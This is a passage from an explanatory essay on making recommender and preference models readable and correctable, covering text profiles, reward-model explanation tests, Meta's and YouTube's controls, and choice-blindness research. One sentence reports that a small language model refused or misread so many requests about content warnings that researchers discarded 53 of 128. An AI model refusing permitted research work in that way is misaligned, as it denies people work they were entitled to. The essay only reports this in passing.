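Öncel and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't significantly harm recommendations. That is reasonable for films but hard to accept for songs, where the three strongest recommenders lost 28% to 32% of their accuracy. The text versions all scored about the same on songs, however good the original recommender was, which suggests that the profile limited accuracy. The researchers withheld titles and artists' names so that the language models couldn't use information about them from training. A description of how songs sound may also be too general to pick out a few dozen from 31,000.

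Adding text can also improve the accuracy of a model that people can't read. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes the written profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners. In a test of predicting which tracks people would play, each method's score was the average of 1 divided by the right track's position in its ranking. The text alone scored 0.937, the company's usual embedding of listening behaviour scored 0.956, and the two together scored 0.962. In search, the ranking improved by 0.9% with the text, 1.7% with the embedding and 2.2% with both, compared with using no information about the listener.

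The text did contain information specific to each listener. When a language model ranked five tracks, it scored 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. Yet adding the text to the embedding improved predictions for only about 30% of listeners. Combining them also has a drawback that these figures don't measure, because a listener who reads the profile sees only part of what determines the recommendations. They can't see the embedding, which predicts better than the text when each is used alone.

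### Simple from the start, or explained afterwards?

Designers disagree about whether to pair a complex model with a separate, readable explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues against it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She says the explanation can't be completely faithful to the complex model, because if it were, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

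Rudin also denies that simple models are usually much less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict about as well. She expects this more generally because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. Having many models that fit made it impossible to tell whether the tenant wanted a balcony or the top floor, but here it lets the designer choose a readable one.

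Some of the evidence from preference models supports her. Ten named dimensions predicted people's film choices about as well as ten unnamed ones, and reward trees with about 20 leaves guided a simulated jet almost as well as neural networks. The tenant's flats are the sort of data she has in mind because they have a few features that everyone understands.

Readable models tend to give up more accuracy on songs, images and long pieces of text. Reward trees trained on the screen of an Atari game did far worse than neural networks, and text profiles performed nearly a third worse than the best recommenders on songs. Researchers may yet find simple models that do better on such data, but a designer has to use what exists. Keeping the full model preserves its accuracy and lets the designer explain it differently to different readers. It also suits a company that already has a model and only wants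 to find out what is wrong with it.

The strength of this case depends on whether the explanations accurately describe the model. A language model can always produce a plausible reason why flat B beat flat A, so the designer needs a way to check whether that reason affected the score.

### Editing an answer to test its explanation

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of chatbot reward models, which score answers without giving reasons. A language model reads two answers to the same question, is told which scored higher, and suggests what quality explains the difference. A second language model then adds that quality to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

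For one question, "Why can cattle fly?", the suggested explanation for why one answer scored higher was that it responded directly before giving any context. The weaker answer began by describing cattle as mammals. The explanation passed two tests. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and moving the better answer's direct reply to the end lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

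The researchers then trained the explainer to imitate explanations that passed both tests and avoid ones that failed. They compared the trained explainer with GPT-4o and with an older method that picks reasons from a fixed list of qualities such as clarity. The table gives the range across three reward models. For the middle column, a language model read each explanation and chose which of the two answers fitted it better.

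| Source of the explanation | Identifies the higher-scoring answer | Passes both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 72–74% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 35–38% |
| Trained explainer | 82–92% | 38–48% |

In the best case, the explanations pointed to the right answer 92% of the time, but only 48% of them passed both edits. An explanation can describe a real difference between two answers without naming anything that affects the score. For example, the better answer might be both friendlier and more detailed, when only the detail affects the reward model's score. The explanation "it prefers the friendlier answer" would still predict the model's choice correctly, so testing whether people can predict its choices would not reveal the error.

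Imprecise edits may have caused some of the failures. Language models gave the edits average precision ratings above 9 out of 10, but rewriting a sentence nearly always changes more than one thing. Imprecise edits can also help a bad explanation pass. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would still pass both tests.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, as the tenant's model shows. Suppose the explanation is that flat B beat flat A because of its balcony. Removing the balcony lowers B from −10.5 to −11.5, and adding one to A raises it from −12 to −11, so the explanation passes. But B would still have won without its balcony. Its shorter commute contributed 2.5 points and the balcony only 1. The edits show that a feature affects the score in the stated direction. To learn whether the feature decided the choice, a designer must also check whether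 the winner changes.

Even so, explanations that pass can expose serious faults in a reward model. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the reward model scored two answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One worked through several steps to reach v = 24, and the other gave v = 4 with no working. Both were wrong, since v = −1, but the first scored much higher. The explanation for the higher score was that the first answer showed its steps. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Anyone reading this would learn that the reward model can give an answer a higher score for showing steps, even when those steps lead to a wrong result.

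He and colleagues used such explanations to find six superficial habits that one reward model favoured, including padding and an overly confident tone. They retrained three reward models on examples in which the worse answer had one of these habits. On a test of resistance to superficial tricks, two of the models improved from 70% to about 78%, while the same amount of ordinary training data brought them to 75% and 76%. The third started at 77% and gained one point. The models' general ability changed little. Explanations that are often wrong can still be useful to developers, who can test each one before acting on it.

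A tenant reading a profile usually has no way to run such tests, so the designer should run them first. The designer should also fit a simple model to the same choices and measure the regret of acting on it. If the regret is a few euros a month, the simple model is the better choice, because the weights the tenant reads are the ones the agent uses. If the gap is large, as it was for songs, the designer will probably keep the full model. The tenant should then know that the profile only describes that model, and that editing it may not change what the model does.

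## How does a person's correction change the model?

Suppose the tenant reads that a balcony is worth €100 a month to them, but they don't care about balconies, so they change the figure to zero. The designer can connect that edit to the model in four ways.

| Route | What the software does with the edit |
|---|---|
| Override | Sets the balcony weight to 0 and keeps it there, whatever the tenant chooses later |
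| Prior | Treats the edit as evidence and combines it with the evidence from the tenant's choices |
| Training data | Turns the edit into extra examples and fits the model to them along with the old ones |
| Internal state | Changes the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to an answer, without retraining the network |

An override is the easiest of these for the tenant to understand, but it can make the model less accurate because the other weights may depend on the old value. In the history where every flat with a balcony was on the top floor, the fitted model gave each feature a weight of 0.5. If the tenant sets the balcony's weight to 0, the top floor's weight stays at 0.5, although the tenant's choices show that the two features together are worth about 1. The software therefore has to refit the other weights after the edit, which would raise the top floor's weight to nearly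 1.

### Weighing the correction against the choices

The prior route needs a measure of how sure each side is. Say the tenant's choices put the balcony weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves about a one-in-six chance that the true weight is negative. The tenant says 0, and the software gives this answer a standard deviation of 0.5, since few people can price a balcony exactly. It then weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The choices have a precision of 1 and the tenant's answer has a precision of 4:

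new weight = (1 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (1 + 4) = 0.2

The precisions add up to 5, so the new standard deviation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The balcony is now worth €20 a month. The film-profile edits that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested work this way, with μ in place of the 4.

Somebody has to choose the 0.5. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee et al., 2016) puts this choice in a separate feedback model. For each possible value of the weight, the feedback model gives the probability of each answer the person might give. A designer can use it to represent how reliable the person's knowledge is. The software can also use it to ask first about the weights where an answer would help most, which matters when there are thousands of weights.

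Later choices can reduce the correction's effect. If the tenant goes on choosing flats until the choices alone put the weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a precision of 16, the same correction leaves the weight at 0.8. That is the right result if the tenant was mistaken about their own preferences, but it will infuriate a tenant who kept renting flats with balconies for some other reason and sees the weight they deleted return.

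### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation assumes that the tenant's answer is independent of the model's estimate, but the tenant has just read that estimate on the screen. If they have no firm view, they may find €100 plausible and confirm it. The software would then combine the model's estimate of 1, which has a precision of 1, with the tenant's answer of 1, which has a precision of 4. The weight stays at 1 and its standard deviation falls to about 0.45, although the answer added no information. An agent that checks with its owner only when it is unsure would then be less likely to ask about balconies.

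Daee and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. They studied it with 48 participants and analysed the results from 45. A linear model predicted the sentiment of reviews from their words, and participants judged how relevant individual words were. The model's error on new reviews was 1.835 without this feedback and 1.744 with it, so the feedback helped even when the software used it without adjustment.

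The remedy assumes that people use Bayes' rule to combine what they see on the screen with what they already know, and it applies the rule in reverse to recover that prior knowledge. This reduced the error to 1.705, making the gain from the feedback about 40% larger.

For example, a tenant might privately think 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After taking into account a displayed estimate of 1 with a precision of 1, the tenant would answer 0.2 with a precision of 5. Software that treated this answer as independent evidence would average it with the model's 1 again and get 0.33, which is too close to the model's first estimate. The remedy subtracts the display's precision from the answer's, leaving 4, and recovers the private view as (5 × 0.2 − 1 × 1)/4 = 0. If a tenant merely repeats the displayed estimate with the same uncertainty, the remaining precision is 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer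 adds no information.

With a single weight, this means accepting the tenant's considered answer instead of averaging it with the model's estimate a second time. This works only if the tenant took the displayed estimate into account. If they ignored the screen and answered 0 from their own knowledge, the software would finish at 0 instead of 0.2 and lose the information from their choices. Asking for the tenant's figure before showing the model's would avoid the problem, but then the tenant couldn't check the model's figure for errors, which was the main reason for having a profile.

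### Turning the correction into examples

Software can also record the edit as a tie between two flats that differ only in the balcony, counting it as half a choice for each flat. From the same starting estimate, one tie lowers the balcony weight to about 0.81. It takes about 16 ties to lower it to 0.2, which changing the prior did in one step. One person's examples have even less effect in a model that many people share.

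This method suits models that have no separate weight for balconies that someone could edit. A neural network can also apply the correction to things the tenant didn't mention, such as roof terraces, though it is hard to predict how far it will generalize. The method is more useful to developers than to tenants because developers can supply thousands of examples, as researchers did when they retrained reward models to stop favouring padded answers.

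### Changing what a chatbot has inferred about its user

TalkTuner, a prototype described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), lets people change a chatbot's internal state while they talk to it. The researchers built it on Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that is far less capable than today's. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, older or poorer, then trained probes to recognise the kind of user from the network's internal activity. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, so its weights form a direction, much like a named dimension. The best probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were right 94 to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

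A dashboard beside the chat displays these four inferences, and the user can pin any of them to a different value. While the model writes its answer, the software adds a multiple of the matching direction to the activity in ten of the network's layers. To test this, Chen and colleagues generated pairs of answers under opposite settings, such as high and low education, and asked GPT-4 which answer went with which setting. GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, when the directions came from a second set of probes trained for control. It was right for only 80 to 93% with the directions that were best for reading the attributes, so the best direction for reading an inference isn't always the best for changing it.

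Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over the whole conversation, it was right more often about men (70%) than about women (59%). Its mistakes could still be informative when they reflected the chatbot's own errors. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, so he could see what to correct.

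The corrections had side effects. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an itinerary for only eight days. A woman who set her gender to male got better answers, which made her trust the chatbot less. The four attributes describe what a person is, and they reflect preferences only through what the network associates with such people. A tenant who tells an assistant that money is tight wants to see the cheap flats first, but would be badly served if the assistant denied that more expensive ones existed.

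### Meta's editable interests

Meta relies mainly on overrides in CLEAR, the system behind the editable interest lists on Instagram and Facebook. Users know the system as Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues, all at Meta, described it in October 2026, when parts of it had been running for more than a year. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* explains that posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label, such as "From Running", which leads back to the controls.

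A language model proposes the interests after reading a condensed record of the user's recent activity. Because a proposed interest may sound plausible but have little support, the software then searches the user's own history for events that support each one. It considers both what a post is about and which other posts the same people tend to engage with. An interest needs at least three supporting events to stay on the list. The events also help identify duplicates, since two phrases supported by the same videos probably describe the same interest.

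The software stores a person's additions and deletions separately from these inferences and gives the person's edits precedence. Otherwise the next update could undo them. If someone deletes reality TV after watching hours of it, their history still supports that interest, and an update based on history alone would put it back. Additions don't need supporting events, because a person can want to see painting videos before having watched any. Inferred interests may expire when their support fades, but edits last until the user changes them. This protects the user's wishes, but an edit can remain after those wishes have changed.

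In a review, 393 users marked the displayed interest as accurate in about 88.5% of 7,261 ratings. Apart from content they had viewed without caring for it, the main reasons they rejected an interest were that it was a passing one (29%) or that they said they didn't have it (21%). Checking interests more strictly against behaviour would probably not remove most of these errors, because only the person can say that an interest is over or never existed.

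The review covers only the displayed interests, so it doesn't measure how many are missing. Another test compared whole profiles with reference profiles written by a language model. In that test, precision is the share of listed interests that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of reference interests that appear in the list.

| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
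| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Meta chose three events, accepting a large loss of recall for a moderate gain in precision. This makes the list look more accurate, but it leaves users with more missing entries to notice. A false entry is easy to delete once it is on the screen, whereas users have to think of a missing one unprompted. Favoring recall would also be defensible for a profile meant to invite corrections.

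### From an edit to a changed feed

Even after storing the edit, a recommender with no record of the user watching painting videos would rank them low. CLEAR therefore searches for matching videos, raises their scores for a while, and reserves a few places near the top of the feed for them. A counter tracks how much the user has recently seen on each topic, so that painting doesn't take over the feed. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook also gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period.

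Guo and colleagues tested these parts by randomly assigning users to five groups and removing one more part for each successive group. They measured how many newly added interests led to a matching video the same day.

| Part removed, in this order | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | none measurable |
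| Search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

A different order of removal might have divided the total differently, but the total is strong evidence that the edits change what people see. Even with everything removed, a substantial share of new interests got a matching video, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows one by chance. Without a comparison group, Meta would have credited those videos to the edits.

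In normal use, among people who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of those interests. A separate AI model judged 87.2% of the matched videos to be on topic. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes an experience that fits both figures. Its reporter added snowboarding and soon got a clip labelled "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing.

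There is less evidence about deletions. In a separate randomised test, pushing down posts that resembled a suppressed interest made that interest reappear 11.8% less often on the same day and 24% less often after four weeks, compared with the existing filter alone. These are relative reductions, so they don't measure how often a deleted topic still appears.

People had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. Users with at least one added interest liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their additions and 9.90% of the others. They were also far more favourable to the matching videos when they used the controls for more or less of something. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds 1.6 percentage points more often, and spent 10% less time on each. This comparison wasn't randomised, and the two sets of videos may differ in other ways, such as length. Perhaps people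 add interests they would like to have but keep watching what they watched before. A company that judged the edits by viewing time alone would conclude that they made the feed worse.

All these figures come from Meta's staff evaluating Meta's product. The list also shows only part of what the recommender has learned. It displays a selection from a longer set of interests, and in a separate evaluation the software could match only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest. The recommender also still keeps the embeddings it has learned from everything the person has watched. Guo and colleagues don't claim to make those embeddings visible, so a user can't rule out errors in the model by checking the list.

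### YouTube's buttons

An earlier study of YouTube shows that a correction can achieve little when the platform treats it as a hint. *Does this button work?*, a 2022 report from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, describes an experiment in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The button sent one of four signals that YouTube already offered or, for a comparison group, no signal. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the videos that the volunteers had rejected.

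| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's chapter on these results, *Meager and inadequate*, points out that people might take the two stronger signals for instructions, while the two weaker ones express a preference. That would fit a platform that obeys instructions and only learns from preferences, but YouTube doesn't publish how it uses each signal. Even after people gave the clearest instruction, rejecting a channel, that channel still supplied about 0.1% of their recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the group whose button did nothing.

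YouTube objected, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is partly fair. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that one click need not remove a topic for good, and that people may have gone on to watch similar videos. But people can't tell from the label "Not interested" how narrowly YouTube will interpret their click.

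Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the "Not interested" button. They had automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then try to get rid of the topic using a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. None of the methods made much difference to the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

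The two results are compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button every time the topic appeared and never watched videos about it. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and otherwise watched whatever they liked. One tie hardly moved the balcony weight but sixteen did, and clicks may also need repeating to have much effect. However, few people will be as persistent as a script, and 44% of the 300 American adults Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know the button existed.

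It also helps if people can see what their correction did. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for controlling feeds on the social network Bluesky. Ten people compared three versions, each with more controls than the last. The extra controls didn't necessarily feel like more effort. People cared more about whether they could check the outcome of a change and repair it. YouTube's users had no such check, and many in Mozilla's survey proceeded by trial and error.

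### Editing a written profile

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a written profile of a user changes the rankings of a recommender that reads it. A language model wrote each profile from 50 films the user had rated. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of something, such as mysteries or films in which the dog dies. The recommender ranked 100 films, half of which had that quality, once with the original profile and once with the edited one.

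The measure is the chance that a film with the quality named in the request ranks above a film without it. Requests for more of a quality raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and requests for less lowered it by 2.7. Both changes are statistically significant across 940 combinations of user and request, but few users would notice them. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked a little better, at 5.9 and 3.8 points, probably because it removed older statements that contradicted the new one.

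Those results come from a recommender that asks a language model to score each film. A faster kind compares the embedding of the profile with the embedding of each film's description. With that kind, requests for less raised the unwanted films by 4.7 points instead of lowering them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning horror in a profile moves its embedding closer to those of horror films, even if the mention is a complaint. Similarly, a tenant who wrote "I don't care about balconies" might be shown more homes with balconies.

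Requests to avoid a genre moved its films by 6.5 points, compared with 1.7 for content warnings and 0.1 for films in which the dog dies. To find out why, the researchers added a note to each film's description stating whether it had the quality to be avoided. With the notes, requests based on content warnings moved the films by 17.2 points, ten times as far as before. The earlier requests had little effect mostly because the recommender lacked information about which films they applied to.

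The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current one would have more information about films. It also refused or misread so many requests about sensitive subjects that the researchers set aside 53 of the 128 content warnings. But any model will lack details that a listing leaves out. If the tenant writes that they can't stand damp and the landlords' descriptions never mention it, the sentence will stay in the profile but won't change where the damp flats are ranked.

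## Can people tell when a model of them is wrong?

People can correct a model of their preferences only if they notice that it is wrong. In the examples so far, the tenant reads that a balcony is worth €100 a month to them and immediately knows that it isn't. But psychologists have found that people are often much less reliable than this at judging statements about themselves, even about a choice they made minutes earlier.

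### Switched faces and reversed opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly switched the chosen face for the other one. Participants missed conspicuous switches and still gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

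*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports a later test with 60 people, who each saw 15 pairs of neutral faces and 15 pairs of sad ones. The researchers switched three choices in each set. People detected 34% of the switches with neutral faces and 18% with sad faces. These figures include switches that people mentioned only afterwards.

Few people have much at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, so moral opinions are a harder test. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) recruited 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden paper slip had peeled away and reversed some of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed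 that it should be permitted. Participants read two reversed statements aloud, heard the experimenter repeat the position, and explained their view.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69% of them missed at least one. They caught more reversals when their opinion was strong, but they still missed 31% of those where their original answer was at the end of the scale. Participants who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than the rest. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

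An experiment on political attitudes came closer to testing a preference profile, because it also gave people a summary of themselves. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political questionnaire before a Swedish general election, putting them in the opposite camp. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the overall score calculated from those answers.

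Detection rates vary between studies. People noticed 40.5% of 264 altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, and corrected 61% of altered questionnaire answers in *Self-delivered misinformation*. Even in the second study, 72% of people missed at least one of their three altered answers. Someone with a 61% chance of catching each error would have only about a 5% chance of catching all six errors in a profile, assuming the errors are independent.

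People may also notice an error and not mention it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of the switches at the time, but more than half of the adolescents said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some had probably kept quiet to be polite, and others probably only believed in hindsight that they had noticed. If politeness stops people from speaking up, a delete button might collect more corrections than an interview.

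People may notice errors in a profile more often than these experiments suggest. The participants had no reason to suspect their own questionnaire, whereas a tenant can be told that a profile is only a guess. But a learned model will seldom reverse someone's opinion. It is more likely to value a balcony at €100 when the right figure is €60, an error that is harder to notice.

People can also reject something that is right. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action.

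### What acceptance and rejection are worth

Suppose 20 of the 100 lines in a set of profiles are wrong, and readers accept half of the wrong lines and 95% of the right ones.

| Reader's response | Right lines | Wrong lines | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 76 | 10 | 12% |
| Reject | 4 | 10 | 71% |

Acceptance lowers the chance that a line is wrong only from 20% to 12%, while rejection raises it to 71%. So software that treats the two responses as equally informative will be too confident in accepted lines. But rejection is strong evidence only if people rarely reject correct lines. If they rejected 20% of correct lines instead of 5%, only 38% of the rejected lines would be wrong.

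A designer can estimate these rates by mixing lines from other people's profiles into each person's own. A tenant who accepts half of the added lines is not checking much, though some of those lines may also be true of the tenant.

### Descriptions that fit anyone

Psychologists have long studied that last possibility. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Bertram Forer (1949) gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual description. The descriptions were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. Students read, for example, that they needed other people to like them and tended to be critical of themselves. On average, they rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

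Language models can easily write sentences that fit almost anyone. "You want a comfortable home but don't like to overpay" would suit nearly every tenant, and a profile full of such lines could get high ratings without containing any information about the person. This is another reason to be cautious about the film experiment, in which people preferred edited profiles that predicted their choices no better than the unedited ones.

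In the music study at Deezer, listeners rated their own profiles higher than profiles of strangers, so they were not just accepting flattering generalities. But their ratings also depended on how the profile was written. Sguerra and colleagues found that ratings differed significantly between the three language models that wrote the profiles, but not between profiles based on a month of listening and those based on a year. Llama's profiles got the highest ratings. They often named artists and tracks, despite instructions not to, and some listeners liked that. One listener gave Gemini's profile 7 out of 7 and the other two models' profiles 4 each, though all three models used the same list of tracks.

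In their comments, the listeners pointed out invented track titles and an electronic act described as a rock band. One listener could not judge statements about artists' countries of origin because they did not know where some of the artists came from. People can check specific statements about familiar things, but such statements also make the software more likely to be visibly wrong. A designer who optimises for high ratings may therefore end up with vague profiles.

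Most research on text profiles doesn't ask the people described whether their profiles are right. Arustashvili and Balog (2025) observe in *SciNUP* that researchers usually judge such profiles by how well they work for recommendation. They built profiles of 1,000 scientists from the scientists' earlier papers and tested them against what the scientists cited later. This measures whether the profiles contain useful information, but it can't show whether the scientists would recognise themselves in them.

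Sguerra and colleagues suggested generating one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender, because ratings and recommendations were only weakly linked. That might please users and improve recommendations, but it would defeat the purpose of inspection, since users would be checking a profile that the recommender doesn't use.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Sometimes a tenant who disagrees with a profile has no settled preference that would make either one right. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles and, separately, to put a price on each gamble. Suppose one gamble gives a 90% chance of winning €10 and the other a 10% chance of winning €90. Both are worth €9 on average. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second, probably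 because naming a price draws their attention to the amount they could win. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

No single utility function fits both answers. Slovic (1995) concluded in *The Construction of Preference* that people often work out what they prefer while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

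The tenant's profile has this problem because it turns choices into prices. The software observed which flats the tenant chose, then displayed the result as "a balcony is worth €100 a month". If the tenant changes the figure to €40, the model may be wrong, or the tenant may value balconies differently when asked to think in euros. Since the model learned from choices, the software could test the correction with another choice, between two flats that are identical except that one has a balcony and costs €70 more a month.

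Reading the profile may also change the preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments have come to like the option they had turned down, at least immediately afterwards. Vogel and colleagues likewise found that wrongly rejecting an outcome changed people's later preferences. A tenant who reads that they love balconies might therefore start choosing homes with them. The profile would then predict the tenant's later choices more accurately, even if it was wrong when they first read it.

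Some preferences are more stable than others. Someone who has commuted for ten years probably has a firmer view of long journeys than of roof terraces, if they have never used one. Corrections about familiar features therefore deserve more weight.

### Does seeing a model's workings expose its mistakes?

Research on models of things other than people's preferences gives mixed results. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Different groups saw models with few or many features, and with visible or hidden workings. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were best at predicting its estimates. However, they did not follow those estimates more closely when they were good, and seeing a model's workings made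 people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers attribute this to information overload.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that better explanations helped people notice a fault. They showed 818 people a model that recommended whether to approve loans. Most participants had no expertise in machine learning. The original version of the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw seven decisions, including opposite ones for a man and a woman who differed only in sex.

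In a comparison of six kinds of chart, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). They also saw more bias, and people who saw more bias trusted the model less. Once the analysis included perceived bias, which accounted for almost all of the relationship, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

Further experiments tested cause and effect by printing each feature's contribution on a chart from which readers had previously had to infer it. This raised comprehension by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and it raised perceived bias and lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. When the researchers substituted a fairer model, trust rose. So people adjusted their trust in the right direction, which is the best evidence here for showing people how a model works.

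The two studies may have found different results because the models made different kinds of mistake. The loan model's general rule was wrong, and the charts showed the contribution of sex in case after case. To catch a bad price estimate, people had to notice something unusual about the flat, and a display of weights may have distracted them. If so, a profile could help the tenant notice that the model overvalues balconies, but not that it gives a houseboat an unreasonable score. The software would have to flag unusual options separately.

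Kaufman and colleagues also found reasons not to rely on people's impressions. How well participants thought they understood correlated only loosely with how well they did (0.33). Adding or removing details on the chart changed how biased they thought the model was and how much they trusted it, even though the model stayed the same and their comprehension barely changed. Participants saw much less bias, and trusted the model much more, when they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse. A tenant who likes the flats on offer may likewise see little reason to question the profile used to choose them.

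### Comparing the model with rules of one's own

People may be better at noticing when a model of them is wrong if they have something to compare it with. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to help decide who gets each donation, and the researchers built it from models of the people involved, including staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations.

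Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. The software fitted a weighted sum to the answers, using a model closely related to Bradley–Terry. In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each feature. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.

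Fifteen people then compared the two models, which the researchers drew as matching graphs labelled only X and Y. Each participant answered 50 new questions, and a researcher went through the graphs with them, along with every question where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Ten people chose the learned model as better representing their beliefs, and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers, and the rules predicted 78%.

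Four of the five who chose their own rules thought these were better at weighing what mattered and leaving out what didn't. They disagreed with patterns in the learned models, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations. So people can find faults in a model of themselves, at least when they have already worked out their own view and someone spends 60 to 90 minutes showing them where the model departs from it. The study didn't plant any errors, so we don't know how many they missed. Many of those who chose the learned model had trained it most recently, which may be why it matched their current thinking.

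The fifth person to choose his own rules, who ran a shelter and food pantry, had a different reason. The learned model predicted 90% of his answers and his rules predicted only 76%, but he didn't trust those answers. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. Higher accuracy could not have changed his mind, because it was measured against the same answers.

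A member of the charity's staff made the opposite choice. Her rules favoured poorer areas, while her answers gave more weight to travel time. She found the rules appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model because it reflected what she considered most important in practice. The two models described what she valued in different frames of mind, so neither was simply mistaken about her, and she had to decide which should count.

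Writing rules also helped people find inconsistencies in their own answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing the rules, they decided that size shouldn't matter, and then checked this against new questions. If the tenant wrote down a few trade-offs before seeing the model's, they would have a similar reference point.

### What people change in summaries of their interests

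In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people use editable summaries of their film preferences without a researcher's help. For eight weeks, they offered these summaries to 1,775 active users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A language model summarised each person's recent interests, the films they had long enjoyed and those they disliked. Only 216 people, or 12%, edited anything.

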